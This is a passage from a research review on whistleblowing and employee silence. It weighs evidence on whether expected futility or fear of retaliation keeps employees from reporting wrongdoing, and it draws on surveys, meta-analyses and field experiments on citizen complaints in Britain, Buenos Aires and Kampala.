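| Retaliation for outside reports | −0.11 | −0.18 | 0.16 |

Expected effectiveness and expected retaliation were about equally weak predictors of reporting inside the company. A correlation of 0.19 accounts for less than 4 percent of the variation in how the accountants ranked. Both expectations stayed in a combined statistical model, though Casal had set a lenient threshold for significance. The model correctly classified 61 percent of the accountants as likely or unlikely to report, compared with 51 percent for simply guessing that all of them were unlikely to. The 61 percent is an optimistic estimate of the model's accuracy, because Casal tested it on the same people he had used to build it.

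Casal's summary of the dissertation gives expected effectiveness more weight than expected retaliation. That is fair for the decision to leave, because only expected effectiveness still predicted leaving when the model included both. But it is not accurate for reporting, which the two predicted about equally well.

The accountants' willingness to report outside the company was unrelated to whether they believed such reports would work. Casal attributed this to a lack of variation in the answers, since more than four in five accountants said they were unlikely to report outside at all. This can't be the whole explanation, because expected retaliation did predict the same answers. His measure may have contributed, because it averaged expectations about outside auditors, government agencies and the news media. An accountant who trusted regulators but distrusted the press would therefore get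 a middling score. Most professionals may also decide on the basis of loyalty, confidentiality or fear before they consider whether an outsider would act. The null result deserves some weight because an international verification body would also be an outside recipient.

The choice of sample may also have weakened the links. The sample of 240 excluded accountants who knew only of fraud that a report had already resolved, and they were probably the most likely to think reporting works.

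Casal and Bogui (2008), in *Predictors of responses to organizational wrongdoing*, analysed a survey of 330 management accountants and found a similar pattern. The intention to stay and report rose with expected effectiveness and fell with expected retaliation. The intention to leave and report also rose with expected effectiveness, which is plausible because an employer has less power over someone who has left, but she may still care about correcting the wrong. The paper is only a partial replication of the dissertation because the two have an author in common, cover the same profession and rely on intentions.

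### How consistent the link is

Nicholls and colleagues' review of 217 studies offers little evidence on how consistent the link is. It lists only one study on whether people thought their organization would handle a report effectively, and one on whether they expected it to act. Both found that people with higher expectations were more willing to report. Fifteen studies linked negative personal consequences to less willingness, and 14 linked the seriousness of the wrong to more. The one study on effectiveness is Casal and Bogui's study of accountants, so citing both it and the review as separate evidence would count the same accountants twice.

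The Board's data also appear more than once. The largest study in the review had 42,020 participants, exactly the number who answered the Board's 2010 survey, so it very likely reuses those answers. Counting papers therefore overstates how many independent groups of people have been studied.

Researchers have studied related beliefs more. Sixteen studies in the review found that people who trusted their organization and its managers were more willing to report. Trust probably includes a belief that managers would act on a report, but it also includes a belief that they wouldn't punish the person who made it. All six studies of perceived behavioural control, a person's sense of being able to carry out an act, also found a positive link with willingness to report. This sense of control is closer to self-efficacy than to perceived efficacy, though someone who thinks nobody will listen may also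 feel unable to report.

Nicholls and colleagues included only studies from peer-reviewed journals, which are less likely to publish null results. Wise's dissertation at Louisiana Tech University, *An analysis of factors proposed to affect the decision to blow the whistle*, reports a null result. Wise gave students descriptions of unethical behaviour at work, with different levels of harm, and asked them to rate how likely they were to report it. Students were more willing to report more harmful behaviour, but their general self-efficacy was not significantly related to their willingness.

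Wise's result is not evidence against perceived efficacy, because a scale of general confidence in coping doesn't show whether the students thought the company would act. To test that belief, Wise would have had to ask the students about the recipient or vary how responsive the recipient was. The result doesn't settle whether self-efficacy matters either, because the one study of it in Nicholls and colleagues' review found a positive link. The two results may differ because Wise measured only a general disposition. In the military base survey, leverage in the particular situation seemed to predict reporting better than a general disposition did.

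The direct studies mostly find the expected relationship, but there are few of them, and the effects on intentions to report are small. The clearest exception concerns reports to recipients outside the organization.

### Intentions and acts

A further difficulty is that people who say they would report wrongdoing may not do it. Bjørkelo and Bye discuss a 2005 meta-analysis by Mesmer-Magnus and Viswesvaran, which found that different factors predict intentions to report and actual reporting. Threats of retaliation, for example, were associated with weaker intentions to report but had no relationship with actual reporting. Mesmer-Magnus and Viswesvaran found only two studies that had measured both, and the average correlation between intention and action was 0.05.

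Taken at face value, that number would make most of this research close to useless for predicting what people do. Of the 217 studies that Nicholls and colleagues reviewed, 187 dealt with hypothetical scenarios or people's general views, and only 30 with past events. We could learn little from the accountants' answers about who actually reported wrongdoing.

The number probably understates the connection between intending to report and reporting. One of the two studies asked fast-food workers whether they would report a colleague who took or gave away an order of French fries, and whether they had reported this kind of theft in the past year. The correlation was 0.18. But the workers answered both questions at the same time, so the researchers were comparing an intention about the future with a past act. Someone who had reported a colleague and suffered for it might well say she would never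 do so again. In a later study of bank employees, those with personal experience of whistleblowing did tend to have weaker intentions to report. The average is also a very weak estimate because it comes from only two results. Bjørkelo and Bye searched for later work that cited the meta-analysis and found 40 papers by August 2012, none of which had linked intentions to acts.

There are still good reasons to expect responses to scenarios to differ from what employees do in real cases. People reading a scenario are told that something wrong has happened, while a real employee often isn't sure what she saw. They also don't risk their income or have to face a supervisor the next day. It's less clear how these differences affect the role of perceived efficacy. When the danger is real, fear may outweigh hopes of success. On the other hand, someone with a lot to lose might think much harder about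 whether a report would work than someone answering a survey.

### What else could produce the link

Studies of actual reporting don't rely on stated intentions, but they usually measure beliefs after people have acted. Bjørkelo and Bye knew of no published field study that had measured the supposed causes of reporting before the reporting itself. They give the example of a 1984 study of federal employees by Miceli and Near. The employees who saw the greatest risk of retaliation were those who had reported outside the organization, followed by silent observers, then internal reporters, and finally people who had seen no wrongdoing. Some of the external reporters may have seen a high risk because they had already suffered retaliation, so the result is weak evidence that perceived risk encourages people to report externally.

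Beliefs about efficacy can change in the same way. An employee who expected her report to work but got no answer may now say that reporting is pointless, which weakens the measured link between expecting success and reporting. An employee whose report succeeded will have more faith in reporting, which strengthens the link. Silent observers also strengthen it if they persuade themselves that a report would have failed, which is easier to live with than having done nothing when it might have helped. A single survey cannot show which effect is larger.

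The strength of employees' evidence may also by itself create a link between expecting a report to work and reporting. In an invented example, 200 employees have seen wrongdoing, half with strong proof and half with weak proof.

| | Strong proof | Weak proof |
|---|---|---|
| Employees | 100 | 100 |
| Expect a report to work | 80 | 20 |
| Chance of reporting, whatever they expect | 60% | 20% |

In this example, expectations have no effect on anyone's decision. Yet 52 of the 100 people who expect a report to work do report (48 with strong proof and 4 with weak), compared with 28 of the 100 who don't expect it to work. Researchers who ignored proof would find a gap of 24 percentage points and might attribute all of it to perceived efficacy. Differences in seriousness could mislead them in the same way. This is a real concern because Miceli and Near found that both proof and seriousness were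 associated with reporting.

Statistical adjustment for proof and seriousness helps, but adjusting for proof can remove some of the effect that researchers want to measure. Strong proof may lead people to report because it convinces them that they will be believed, and perceived efficacy would then be part of how proof affects reporting. The unadjusted estimate is therefore likely to be too high, but the adjusted estimate may be too low.

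Studies of current employees also miss people who have left. The Board surveyed current federal employees, and the accountants described the companies they still worked for. In Casal's data, expecting inside reports to fail was more strongly associated with wanting to leave than with unwillingness to report. If the employees who most doubt that reporting works quit, surveys of current staff will understate how common that doubt was when people first saw the wrongdoing. Some employees may also quit over wrongdoing they never report, and a study that sorts people only into reporters and silent observers has no category for them.

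A study that followed employees over time could address several of these problems. Researchers would ask employees what they expected a report to achieve, return a year later to find out who had seen wrongdoing and what they did, and try to trace those who had left. At the 2010 rate, about 11 percent of federal employees would see wrongdoing in a year. If 30 percent of those reported it, a starting group of 3,000 would yield about 100 reporters and 230 silent observers. The Board's 2010 survey was 14 times that size, so a large enough sample is feasible. Linking each person's answers from one year to the next would be harder, because researchers would have to keep some record of who they are, and the people with the most to report may be the least willing to allow that.

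## Futility compared with fear as a cause of silence

The federal employees who told the Merit Systems Protection Board that nothing would be done had seen wrongdoing and told nobody, as had those who said they feared reprisal. Two workers at a meat-processing plant might notice that their shift is breaking a hygiene rule in a way that could kill a customer. One has concluded that the managers know and don't care. The other thinks the managers would fix the problem and then cut his hours for raising it. A supervisor who hears nothing from either worker cannot tell which reason is keeping each of them silent. A guarantee of anonymity might persuade the second worker to speak, but it would do little to persuade the first.

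### How researchers divided silence

Pinder and Harlos called the frightened worker's silence quiescence and the resigned worker's silence acquiescence. In Psych Safety's summary of their chapter, quiescent employees know that something is unjust, know they have alternatives and have not given up. They feel fear, anger and cynicism, and a small push can get them to speak. Acquiescent employees accept the situation as normal and are barely aware of any alternative. They mainly feel resigned, and it takes a large public event to get them to speak. Pinder and Harlos illustrated this with the assault and harassment allegations in the Canadian military in 1998, when the first published accounts showed other victims that they did not belong to a deviant minority. The chapter has no data, so its claims are hypotheses, and it concerns only people who were themselves mistreated.

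Acquiescence in this sense goes further than low perceived efficacy. An engineer who estimates that a complaint about skipped brake tests has a 2 percent chance of success still knows her alternatives, and may be furious. Good evidence that the recipient had changed would probably sway her, but someone who no longer thinks of the skipped tests as a problem might not even notice that evidence. Later questionnaires tend to merge the two cases by counting any silence that comes from a sense of futility as acquiescent.

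Van Dyne, Ang and Botero (2003), in *Conceptualizing Employee Silence and Employee Voice as Multidimensional Constructs*, sorted silence by motive into acquiescent, defensive and prosocial silence. Prosocial silence comes from a wish to protect other people. They also argued that observers misread people's motives for silence more often than their motives for speaking. If so, a manager's impression of why staff are quiet is poor evidence of the actual reason.

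Knoll and van Dick (2013), in *Do I Hear the Whistle…?*, built scales to measure these three motives and a fourth, selfish one, such as avoiding extra work. They were interested partly in silence about illegal and immoral practices. Knoll, Götz and colleagues (2021), in *International differences in employee silence motives*, adapted a questionnaire on the same four motives to 21 languages and tested it on 8,222 people in 33 countries. The four motives appeared as separate factors in the responses, so employees in many countries seem to distinguish resignation from fear when a questionnaire asks about both.

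### Which reason people give more often

For *An Exploratory Study of Employee Silence* (2003), Milliken, Morrison and Hewlin interviewed 40 full-time employees who were taking part-time management classes at a large urban university. Thirty-four said they had at least once felt unable to raise an important concern with their bosses. Most gave more than one reason for staying silent.

| Expected result of speaking up | Share of the 40 | Number |
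|---|---|---|
| A bad label, such as "troublemaker" | 30% | 12 |
| Damaged relationships | 27.5% | 11 |
| No effect | 25% | 10 |
| Retaliation or punishment | 22.5% | 9 |
| Harm to someone else | 20% | 8 |

Whether more people cited fear or futility depends on what counts as fear. If it means only fear of punishment, one more person cited futility. If it also includes fear of a bad name or of losing colleagues' goodwill, fear was more common, because at least 12 people gave a reason of that kind. The interviewers also asked when people had felt "unable" to speak openly, and someone who had decided it wasn't worth the effort might not have considered themselves unable. The sample is too small for a difference of one or two people to mean much.

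Few of these silences concerned misconduct. The interviewees most often mentioned the poor performance of a colleague or boss (37.5 percent) and problems with how the organization worked (35 percent). Only 20 percent mentioned ethics or fairness, and 17.5 percent mentioned harassment or abuse.

In two larger surveys, futility was a more common reason for silence than fear. Lean Blog's *Is Fear the Only Reason Employees Don't Speak Up at Work?* (2015) quotes results from an article co-written by the management scholar Burris. In the 2009 Cornell National Social Survey, 26 percent of respondents said they had withheld problems or ideas for improvement because speaking up seemed futile, and 20 percent because they feared the consequences for themselves. In a large multinational company, futility was 1.8 times as common as fear as a reason for withholding ideas from a direct supervisor. Both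 surveys were about ordinary problems and suggestions. An employee who proposes a better filing system has little to fear, but a busy manager may well ignore her.

In *Echoes of Silence*, Whiteside and Barclay (2012) asked 91 business students in Canada to imagine having a good idea for a company's storage system, and another 152 to imagine knowing about a health and safety violation at a meat-processing plant that could cause illness or death. The students then rated how much various reasons influenced their decision whether to speak up. Later, 308 full-time employees in the United States rated the reasons they most often held back their views at work. All ratings ran from 1 to 5.

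| | Storage idea (students) | Safety violation (students) | Own workplace (employees) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average futility rating | 2.70 | 2.16 | 2.73 |
| Average fear rating | 2.95 | 3.16 | 3.10 |
| Correlation between the two | 0.41 | 0.55 | 0.64 |

Fear had a higher average than futility all three times, and its lead was about four times as large for the violation as for the storage idea. This makes sense if people expect any manager to take a deadly hazard more seriously than a storage plan. But the averages are hard to compare, because some fear statements, such as not wanting to seem difficult or rude, are easy to agree with. The futility scale also includes having no time or opportunity to speak, which has little to do with whether anyone would act. Whiteside and Barclay also changed some statements between the two scenarios.

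Futility seems to be the more common reason for silence about ideas and inefficiencies, but fear seems to be as common or more common when the subject is misconduct. The Board's surveys found futility well ahead of fear, which fits this pattern because most of the wrongdoing that employees described was waste. Leicht's *What Employees Aren’t Telling You (And Why)* also fits. It uses data from the compliance firm Ethisphere and finds that fear of retaliation and the expectation of inaction were the top two reasons for not reporting misconduct, tied among non-managers. The studies differ so much in their questions and samples that the pattern could be a coincidence.

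### Speaking up and holding back as separate behaviours

Sherf, Parke and Isaakyan (2021), in *Distinguishing Voice and Silence at Work*, examined whether two beliefs relate differently to voice and silence, rather than relying on people's stated reasons. The first is perceived impact, the sense that speaking up makes a difference, which is close to perceived efficacy. The second is psychological safety, the sense that one can take risks with other people without suffering for it. The researchers argued that voice belongs to a psychological system for pursuing rewards and silence to one for avoiding threats. If so, perceived impact should matter more for voice and safety more for silence.

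They tested this by combining earlier studies in a meta-analysis. According to Psych Safety's summary, it covered 162 papers, with over 50,000 respondents on voice and roughly 12,500 on silence. Voice and silence correlated at only −0.15, so people who spoke up more often were only slightly less likely to hold things back. Perceived impact accounted for 67 percent of the explained variation in voice, compared with 28 percent for safety. For silence, safety accounted for 85 percent and perceived impact for 11 percent. These are shares of the variation the predictors explained together, so they don't show how strongly either belief predicts voice or silence in absolute terms.

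Sherf and colleagues found the same pattern when they surveyed people repeatedly over six months. Perceived impact and safety predicted later voice and silence, but not the reverse. This makes it less likely that people form the beliefs afterwards to justify what they did. It doesn't rule out a shared cause of the beliefs and the behaviour, such as the arrival of a good manager.

Futility may still keep people quiet about wrongdoing, even though the silence figures suggest it has little effect, because those figures describe how often people speak up and hold back across many issues. A nurse who suggests six changes to the rota and conceals one medication error would rank high on both voice and silence. On any single issue, as Sherf and colleagues acknowledge, voice and silence remain opposites, so anything that makes an employee more likely to report a particular fraud also makes her less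 likely to stay silent about it. Futility and fear could therefore both matter, and the meta-analysis doesn't show which matters more when the subject is wrongdoing.

The evidence counts against treating whistleblowing purely as a matter of courage. Sherf and colleagues argued that warning about a problem is a form of voice, as suggesting an improvement is, because the person who warns takes on a risk to protect the group. Their data supported this view, contrary to some researchers' earlier assumption that warnings mainly reflect a wish to avoid harm. Reporting wrongdoing looks more like a warning than a suggestion. If it follows the same pattern as other forms of voice, people need to expect some effect before they speak, however safe they feel.

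### Why futility and fear are hard to separate

Researchers who measure futility and fear separately find that the two are strongly correlated. The correlation was 0.64 among employees in Whiteside and Barclay's study, and would be about 0.75 after correcting for measurement error. The two attitudes are still distinct, since a statistical model that treated them as one fitted the answers clearly worse. But they overlap so much that researchers who measured only one could easily attribute the other's effects to it.

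Futility and fear probably overlap partly because both depend on who receives the complaint. A manager who ignores complaints is also unlikely to stop a supervisor from punishing the person who complained. One woman interviewed by Milliken and colleagues knew that a coworker had complained to the boss and been told that she had got what she deserved. The woman concluded that she "wouldn't get anywhere" and that people would only think worse of her. Her coworker's experience had given her both reasons to stay silent, and there may be no good answer to which one caused her silence, because either might have been enough.

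Lack of power could also produce both a sense of futility and fear. Morrison, See and Pan ran a laboratory experiment and surveyed healthcare workers and employees in a range of industries. According to NYU Stern's summary, they found that employees' feeling that they have little power relative to others at work is a key factor in silence. A junior employee has less influence over what managers do and fewer ways to defend herself if they retaliate, so she may be right both to doubt that a report would work and to fear the consequences.

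Futility and fear may also strengthen each other. Milliken and colleagues cite research showing that frightened people recall information that matches their fear and so may overestimate the danger. Fear might also make people more pessimistic about whether a report will work, though the cited research doesn't establish this. Conversely, an employee who expects nothing to come of a complaint may find even a small risk unacceptable.

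### Whether futility is an excuse for fear

A sceptic could argue that most employees who cite futility as their reason for staying silent were actually afraid. They may find it easier to blame the organization by saying that nothing would have changed than to admit fear, which may feel like confessing to cowardice. If many people answer this way, surveys overstate futility and understate fear, and an organization that responds by publicizing its investigations is addressing the wrong problem.

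There is some evidence that people don't fully know why they stay silent. In *A multi-level approach to direct and indirect relationships*, Knoll, Neves and colleagues studied 696 employees in 129 teams and 67 organizations, looking at beliefs they took for granted about when speaking up is risky or inappropriate. One such belief is that managers will take criticism of current practice as an attack. These beliefs helped explain employees' motives for silence even after accounting for how open the team's manager was and how welcoming the organization was to employees' views. People can describe such beliefs when asked, but usually don't notice being guided by them. Ragan's *5 reasons employees keep their mouths shut* quotes earlier research by Detert and Edmondson, who found that the reluctance sometimes feels like "a sense of inappropriateness" rather than intense fear. Someone who feels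 this way might well cite futility when asked for a reason, but this research doesn't show that people who cite futility are really afraid.

Many people readily admit to fear, which weakens the sceptic's case. The most common worry in the interviews was being labelled negatively, even though interviewees were speaking face to face with a researcher. In Whiteside and Barclay's studies, participants rated fear higher than futility. Fear can also be a more flattering excuse than futility. "I would have lost my job, and I have children" may earn more sympathy than "I didn't think it was worth the trouble", especially when someone was hurt because nobody spoke. Some people who had given up may therefore say they were afraid.

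Whiteside and Barclay's experiments also give some reason to think that futility is more than an excuse people use to hide fear. They told half the students that the imaginary company treated its staff fairly and the other half that it did not. Unfairness raised futility ratings by 0.89 points for the storage idea and 0.86 for the safety violation, more than one standard deviation each time. It raised fear ratings by only 0.37 and 0.42 points, and the first of these increases narrowly missed statistical significance. If people who cited futility were really just afraid, the two ratings should have risen by similar amounts. But an unfair company may simply make futility a more believable excuse, which is hard to rule out when students are judging an imaginary company.

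Among the employees, those who rated futility higher also rated their own job performance lower (a correlation of −0.25), while the correlation for fear was only −0.10 and not statistically significant. Whiteside and Barclay suggest that people who are afraid for their jobs can't risk letting their work slip. Some people who cite futility are probably hiding fear, but assuming that all of them are would mean ignoring these differences.

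### An experiment that would separate them

Asking people why they stayed silent will not settle whether fear or futility matters more, but an experiment with four groups of employees might. One group would get stronger protection from retaliation, another would see the recipient act on reports, a third would get both, and a fourth would get neither. Researchers would then count each group's reports of real problems.

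Under the formula introduced earlier, a person reports if D × V + E exceeds q × L. In this invented example, E is zero and V is 100. Protection halves the expected loss from retaliation, q × L, and visible action adds 15 percentage points to D, the amount by which a report raises the chance of correction.

| Employee | D × V at the start | q × L at the start | Protection only | Visible action only | Both |
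|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Silent from futility | 2 | 10 | Silent | Reports | Reports |
| Silent from fear | 20 | 38 | Reports | Silent | Reports |
| Silent from both | 2 | 30 | Silent | Silent | Reports |
| Close to reporting | 10 | 15 | Reports | Reports | Reports |

All four employees stay silent if nothing changes. With protection alone, the first still doesn't report, because her expected loss falls from 10 units to 5 but she expects only 2 units of good from reporting. With visible action alone, the second still doesn't report, because the good she expects rises from 20 units to 35, still less than the 38 she expects to lose.

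In a real experiment, researchers would see only the share of each group that reported. Futility would be the more common obstacle if visible action raised reporting much more than protection did, and fear would be if protection raised it more. Suppose that 30 percent report with neither change, 33 percent with protection, 34 percent with visible action and 50 percent with both. The separate gains add up to only 7 points, while the combined gain is 20, so many people must have needed both changes. If the combined gain were smaller than the sum, either change alone would have been enough for more people than needed both.

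Each change would have to affect only the belief it targets. But a promise of anonymity may lead employees to expect that nobody will take their report seriously, which lowers D, and firing a manager who broke the rules may suggest that the organization will protect whoever reported him, which lowers q. Researchers would have to ask employees about both beliefs after the change. They could also ask silent employees for their reasons beforehand and see which change each one responded to. If protection alone persuaded many of those who had cited futility to report, the sceptic would have a good case.

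None of the studies above did this. The experiment with garment workers in Bangladesh comes closest to testing protection alone, because it hid individual answers without giving workers any new reason to expect action.

Until someone runs the full experiment, organizations have to guess which obstacle they face. *Why People Don't Always Speak Up At Work* quotes Sherf and colleagues, who say that organizations "may need a voice system and a silence system". The first would show people that speaking up has results, and the second would make it less risky. For the first, UNC Executive Development's *Employees Have a Voice* advises managers to tell employees what happened to their ideas and why they dropped any of them. For the second, it recommends protecting people who raise sensitive subjects from backlash and perhaps inviting such comments in a different setting. It adds that many managers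 avoid asking for input because they lack the authority to act on it. Their employees are right to think that reporting to them is futile, and need someone with more power to report to.

Trying one measure at a time could give misleading results. In the example, employees who are silent because of both futility and fear stay silent if the organization offers only protection or only visible action. If most silent employees were like that, an organization could set up an anonymous hotline, get almost no reports and conclude that fear was not the problem. It could then replace the hotline with publicized investigations and again get almost no reports.

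## How responses to earlier reports change later reporting

Employees probably judge whether a report will work largely by what happened to earlier ones. Someone who complained and heard nothing back has direct evidence. Her colleagues may know only what she tells them, or they may notice that a supervisor with a bad reputation still has his job. Any of them can draw the wrong conclusion, because the recipient may have acted on the report without telling anyone.

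### What people learn from an unanswered report

Milliken and colleagues interviewed a man who worked in information systems and had raised a concern about some policies. He was told that he should shut up and that he was becoming a troublemaker. He said he would have taken the concern further but couldn't risk his job, and that he had gone into a "detached mode" and become a "yes man". He learned from the response that complaining was dangerous and that nobody wanted to hear it.

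An invented example shows how much silence alone could lower expectations. Suppose an employee thinks her manager is equally likely to be responsive, acting on 60 percent of reports, or unresponsive, acting on 10 percent. She therefore expects a 35 percent chance that he will act on her first report. If she learns that he ignored it, she should now think there is a 31 percent chance that he is responsive and a 25 percent chance that he would act on her next report. If he ignored that one too, the chance that he would act on a third should fall to 18 percent.

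Suppose that managers of both kinds tell the reporter about only a quarter of the actions they take. Silence is then weak evidence of inaction, and an employee who knew this would lower her estimate only from 35 to 33 percent. If she took silence to mean inaction, she would lower it to 25 percent, just as if her manager had ignored her. A manager who corrects problems quietly can therefore get a reputation for ignoring them.

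People who stop reporting problems also stop learning whether reports get a response. Buntaine, Nielson and Skaggs (2019), in *Escaping the Disengagement Dilemma*, describe this trap in dealings between citizens and governments. Citizens who expect officials to ignore them don't report problems, so they have few chances to find out that they were wrong, and officials lack the information they need to do better. Similarly, an employee who gave up on reporting under one manager could stay silent for years under a more responsive successor.

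Colleagues' experiences can discourage people who have never reported anything, as with the woman whose coworker complained and was told she had got what she deserved. These stories probably make reporting look worse than it is, because successful complaints often end in a private settlement or a discreet transfer, while people whose complaints failed have good reason to talk about them. Colleagues can also directly discourage people who report. Canadian HR Reporter's *Sexual harassment victims often 'silenced' by others* describes a study of women in academia who raised harassment with colleagues, supervisors or human resources and were often told to move on and stop raising it. The study describes the women as "compelled to acquiescence".

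People can also judge whether reporting works by whether they see wrongdoers go unpunished. *Broken Cities* (Trucco, 2017) cites research by Botero, Ponce and Shleifer that linked citizens' likelihood of complaining about officials' misconduct to their expectation that a police officer who breaks the law will be punished. This is only an association, and people in well-policed places may differ in other ways. Employees may also wrongly conclude that reporting failed when a supervisor who did wrong keeps his job, since it's possible that nobody reported him or that his employer disciplined him in private.

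### When a formal channel makes things worse

In 2000 the organizational scholars Morrison and Milliken introduced the idea of a climate of silence, in which employees widely believe that speaking up is futile or dangerous. A new recruit can pick up this belief from coworkers without testing it, and it may outlast the manager who caused it. The Society Pages' *Organizational harassment and a culture of secrecy* (2017) lists their article among research on harassment, where lost job opportunities and fear of retaliation are among the most common reasons for not reporting.

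Deaf ear syndrome is an organization's failure to respond to complaints. Peirce, Smolinski and Rosen used the term in 1998 for inaction on sexual harassment complaints. Psych Safety's *Voices Unheard* summarizes a later classification of ways employees' concerns go unheard. Some workplaces, often small firms, have no channel for complaints. Others have one, but complaints get lost among managers' other work. With a deaf ear, managers hear the complaint but discount it, as they did at Bundaberg hospital in Australia by setting a high bar for evidence.

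An employee waiting for a reply may be unable to tell whether managers are ignoring the report or have too many to handle. More staff could clear a backlog, but would not help if managers have decided not to believe complaints. Grievance procedures can also obstruct the complaints they are supposed to handle, as Marshall (2005) described in *Idle Rights*, a study of women's responses to unwanted sexual attention at work.

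Karen Harlos wrote about the deaf ear syndrome and frustration effects in a 2001 article on voice systems that fail. The frustration effect is the idea that people who use a formal channel without result end up thinking worse of the organization than if it had offered no channel. One possible reason is that a channel raises hopes. Another is that employees who have filed a complaint can no longer suppose that managers don't know about the problem.

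Research on consultation has reached similar conclusions. *When Employees Stop Talking and Start Fighting* (de Vries, Jehn and Terwel, 2012) uses the term "pseudo voice" for when managers invite employees to speak without intending to consider what they say. According to strategy+business (2011), the study found that employees who conclude that a manager is only paying lip service are likely to stop giving input and to take out their frustration on colleagues. *When Companies Pretend To Listen* (Gaskell, 2025) summarizes a study of unionization among Disneyland puppeteers. The study calls listening without follow-through "voice veneer", and Gaskell says that it leaves employees disillusioned.

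None of this quite establishes that a failing channel is worse than no channel. Showing that would require comparing people whose complaints failed with similar people who had nowhere to complain. People whose complaints failed would be angry about the original wrong anyway, and those who use a channel may care more to begin with. *When Voice Matters*, Bashshur and Oc's review of research on what follows when employees speak up, found mixed effects. Still, it would be unwise to assume that an unused or understaffed hotline does no harm.

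### An audit firm's earlier response

Curtis and Taylor (2009), in *Whistleblowing in public accounting*, found that auditors who trusted their firm to investigate and act on an incident said they were more likely to report it. The study resembles the accountants' survey described earlier and has the same weakness, because auditors who trust their firm may differ from the rest in other ways.

In a later study, *Whistleblowing in audit firms*, Taylor and Curtis (2013) asked 106 senior auditors how likely they were to report unethical behaviour by colleagues. The auditors were more willing to report a peer than a superior, and more willing to report a superior when the firm's earlier response had been strong than when it had been weak.

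The earlier response plausibly matters when the wrongdoer is senior because auditors may assume that a firm will discipline a junior colleague but doubt that it would discipline someone who brings in clients. A strong earlier response would then raise D, the amount by which a report increases the chance of correction. It might also lower q, the chance of retaliation, since auditors might expect a firm that has disciplined one superior to restrain another. The result therefore supports the idea that a record of action encourages reporting, but it doesn't show whether this is because auditors expect correction or because they fear retaliation less. It is also based on what auditors said they would do rather than on their actual behavior.

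### Potholes, pavements and rubbish

The best evidence on what people do after a response comes from residents who complain to local governments. In *The Effect of Bureaucratic Responsiveness on Citizen Participation*, Sjoberg, Mellon and Peixoto studied FixMyStreet, a British website that forwards reports of potholes, broken streetlights and similar problems to the local council. They analyzed 399,364 reports that 154,957 users submitted between 2007 and 2013. Anyone can mark a problem as fixed, and the site emails the person who reported it if somebody else does.

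In the raw data, 24.1 percent of users whose first problem was marked as fixed submitted a second report, compared with 13.6 percent of the rest. But the users who had reported the problems marked most of the fixes themselves, and someone who returns to the site to do that is already active. Sjoberg and colleagues therefore excluded these users and counted only fixes that others had marked within 35 days. They also adjusted for the council, the date and whether the user had attached a photo, which they treated as a sign of commitment. They estimated that 18.2 percent of users would report again if their first problem was fixed and 11.6 percent if it was not, a relative increase of 57 percent.

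Sjoberg and colleagues don't claim to have shown cause and effect. Councils may respond more readily to clear, polite reports, and people who write those may be more likely to report again anyway. Excluding users who marked their own repairs may also have widened the gap. Some users who would have done so stay in the "fixed" group because somebody else marked the repair first, while the comparison group includes people whose problem was fixed but who didn't say so, and they are presumably less active than average. Over a full year, having attached a photo predicted the number of further reports better than having the first problem fixed, which suggests that, in the long run, the sort of person who reports matters more than one good experience.

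Trucco's experiment in Buenos Aires deals with most of these problems. In September 2015 the city had a backlog of complaints about broken pavements. Trucco and the city government selected 1,096 of them, each from a different person and a different block, and randomly chose 509 to address first. In the month after repairs began, complaints about other problems rose by about 20 percent on the repaired blocks and the blocks next to them. Complaints about pavements and trees, the categories in which the city had the most unmet requests, rose by about 60 percent.

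The increase came from residents other than the original complainants, mostly people who had made no complaint since at least January 2013. The original complainants contacted the city more often about faults in the new repair, but they didn't ask for any other work. This seems to conflict with the FixMyStreet result, where a fix was associated with more reports from the same person. One possible explanation is that the complaints had been outstanding for an average of 270 days, so a repair was weak evidence that the city was attentive. Or the original complainants may have had nothing else to complain about.

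Trucco gives several reasons to doubt that repairs merely reminded people about broken pavements without changing what they expected of the city. Faster repairs led to more new complaints, and repairs that came after more than eight months had no clear effect. In separate data on 22,315 blocks, complaints rose after the city did work that residents or their local representatives had requested, but not after work that officials had started on their own. Complaints also did not rise after gas, water and electricity companies dug up the pavement, which would have drawn just as much attention to its condition.

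Trucco concludes that residents responded mainly to signs that the city was willing to act, rather than signs that it was able to. Any repair shows that the city can mend a pavement, but only a repair that follows a request shows that it responds to residents. This interpretation requires neighbours to know, or at least suspect, that somebody had asked for the work. The comparison between repairs from different sources was also not randomized. Few residents would doubt that a city can mend a pavement, so the result is weak evidence about cases in which people seriously doubt the recipient's ability.

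### How low expectations can sustain themselves

Trucco also offers a model of why some places might get stuck with few complaints and poor service. In the model, residents complain if the chance of a repair, multiplied by its value to them, outweighs the trouble of complaining. The government gains support by making repairs and loses support from people whose complaints it ignores, so it has more reason to act when more people complain. The same place can therefore have two stable outcomes, one with few complaints and few repairs and one with many of both.

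Suppose, with invented numbers, that 1,000 residents each know of a problem. If they expect the city to act on 10 percent of complaints, only 50 complain, and at that volume the city finds it worthwhile to act on only 10 percent. If they expect it to act on 70 percent, 600 complain, and the city does act on 70 percent. The residents' expectations are correct in both cases. A brief improvement that raises expectations from 10 to 20 percent might bring 120 complaints, which is still too few for the city to keep sending crews, so expectations would fall again. Only a larger improvement would lead to a lasting change.

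Buenos Aires showed some sign of this feedback. In the six months after the experiment, the city did more work on trees on the treated blocks, but only where many complaints about trees had already built up. A manager who receives complaints about misconduct may have different incentives. If complaints embarrass him and ignoring them makes them stop, he benefits when people expect little from reporting, and he has no reason to break the cycle.

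### The experiment in Kampala

Buntaine and colleagues tested whether responding to residents' reports keeps them reporting over several weeks. In November 2015 and June 2016, they worked with the city authority in Kampala, Uganda, to recruit residents to answer text messages about rubbish collection. All of them received 15 questions over eight weeks in July and August 2016. In randomly chosen zones, residents also received a phone call halfway through and two to five messages a week saying the authority had received their reports and used them to plan its work. The authority drew up weekly plans for these zones and acted on them. In the other zones, nobody acknowledged the reports, and the authority didn't see them until the eight weeks were over.

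| | Recruited in 2015 | Recruited in 2016 |
|---|---|---|
| Sent at least one usable report, no response | 17.5% | 34.4% |
| Sent at least one usable report, with responses | 26.7% | 38.8% |
| Change in reports per person | +0.71 (79% more) | No clear change |

The effect on the 2015 recruits is large in relative terms, but across both groups it was only about 0.36 extra reports per person over 15 questions. Responding to reports also brought in more unusable messages, which someone had to sort. Part of the difference could have arisen because the authority moved its crews away from the zones that got no response, though worse service there would be more likely to increase complaints than reduce them.

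Buntaine and colleagues think that responses mattered more to the 2015 recruits because they had been reporting for longer and had more time to revise their expectations. This can be only part of the explanation, because the 1,034 recruits sent only 493 valid reports in their first round, in 2015. More than half therefore sent none and had no reports of their own to learn from. Perhaps the responses won back people who had lost interest, while the new recruits were still curious enough to take part without them.

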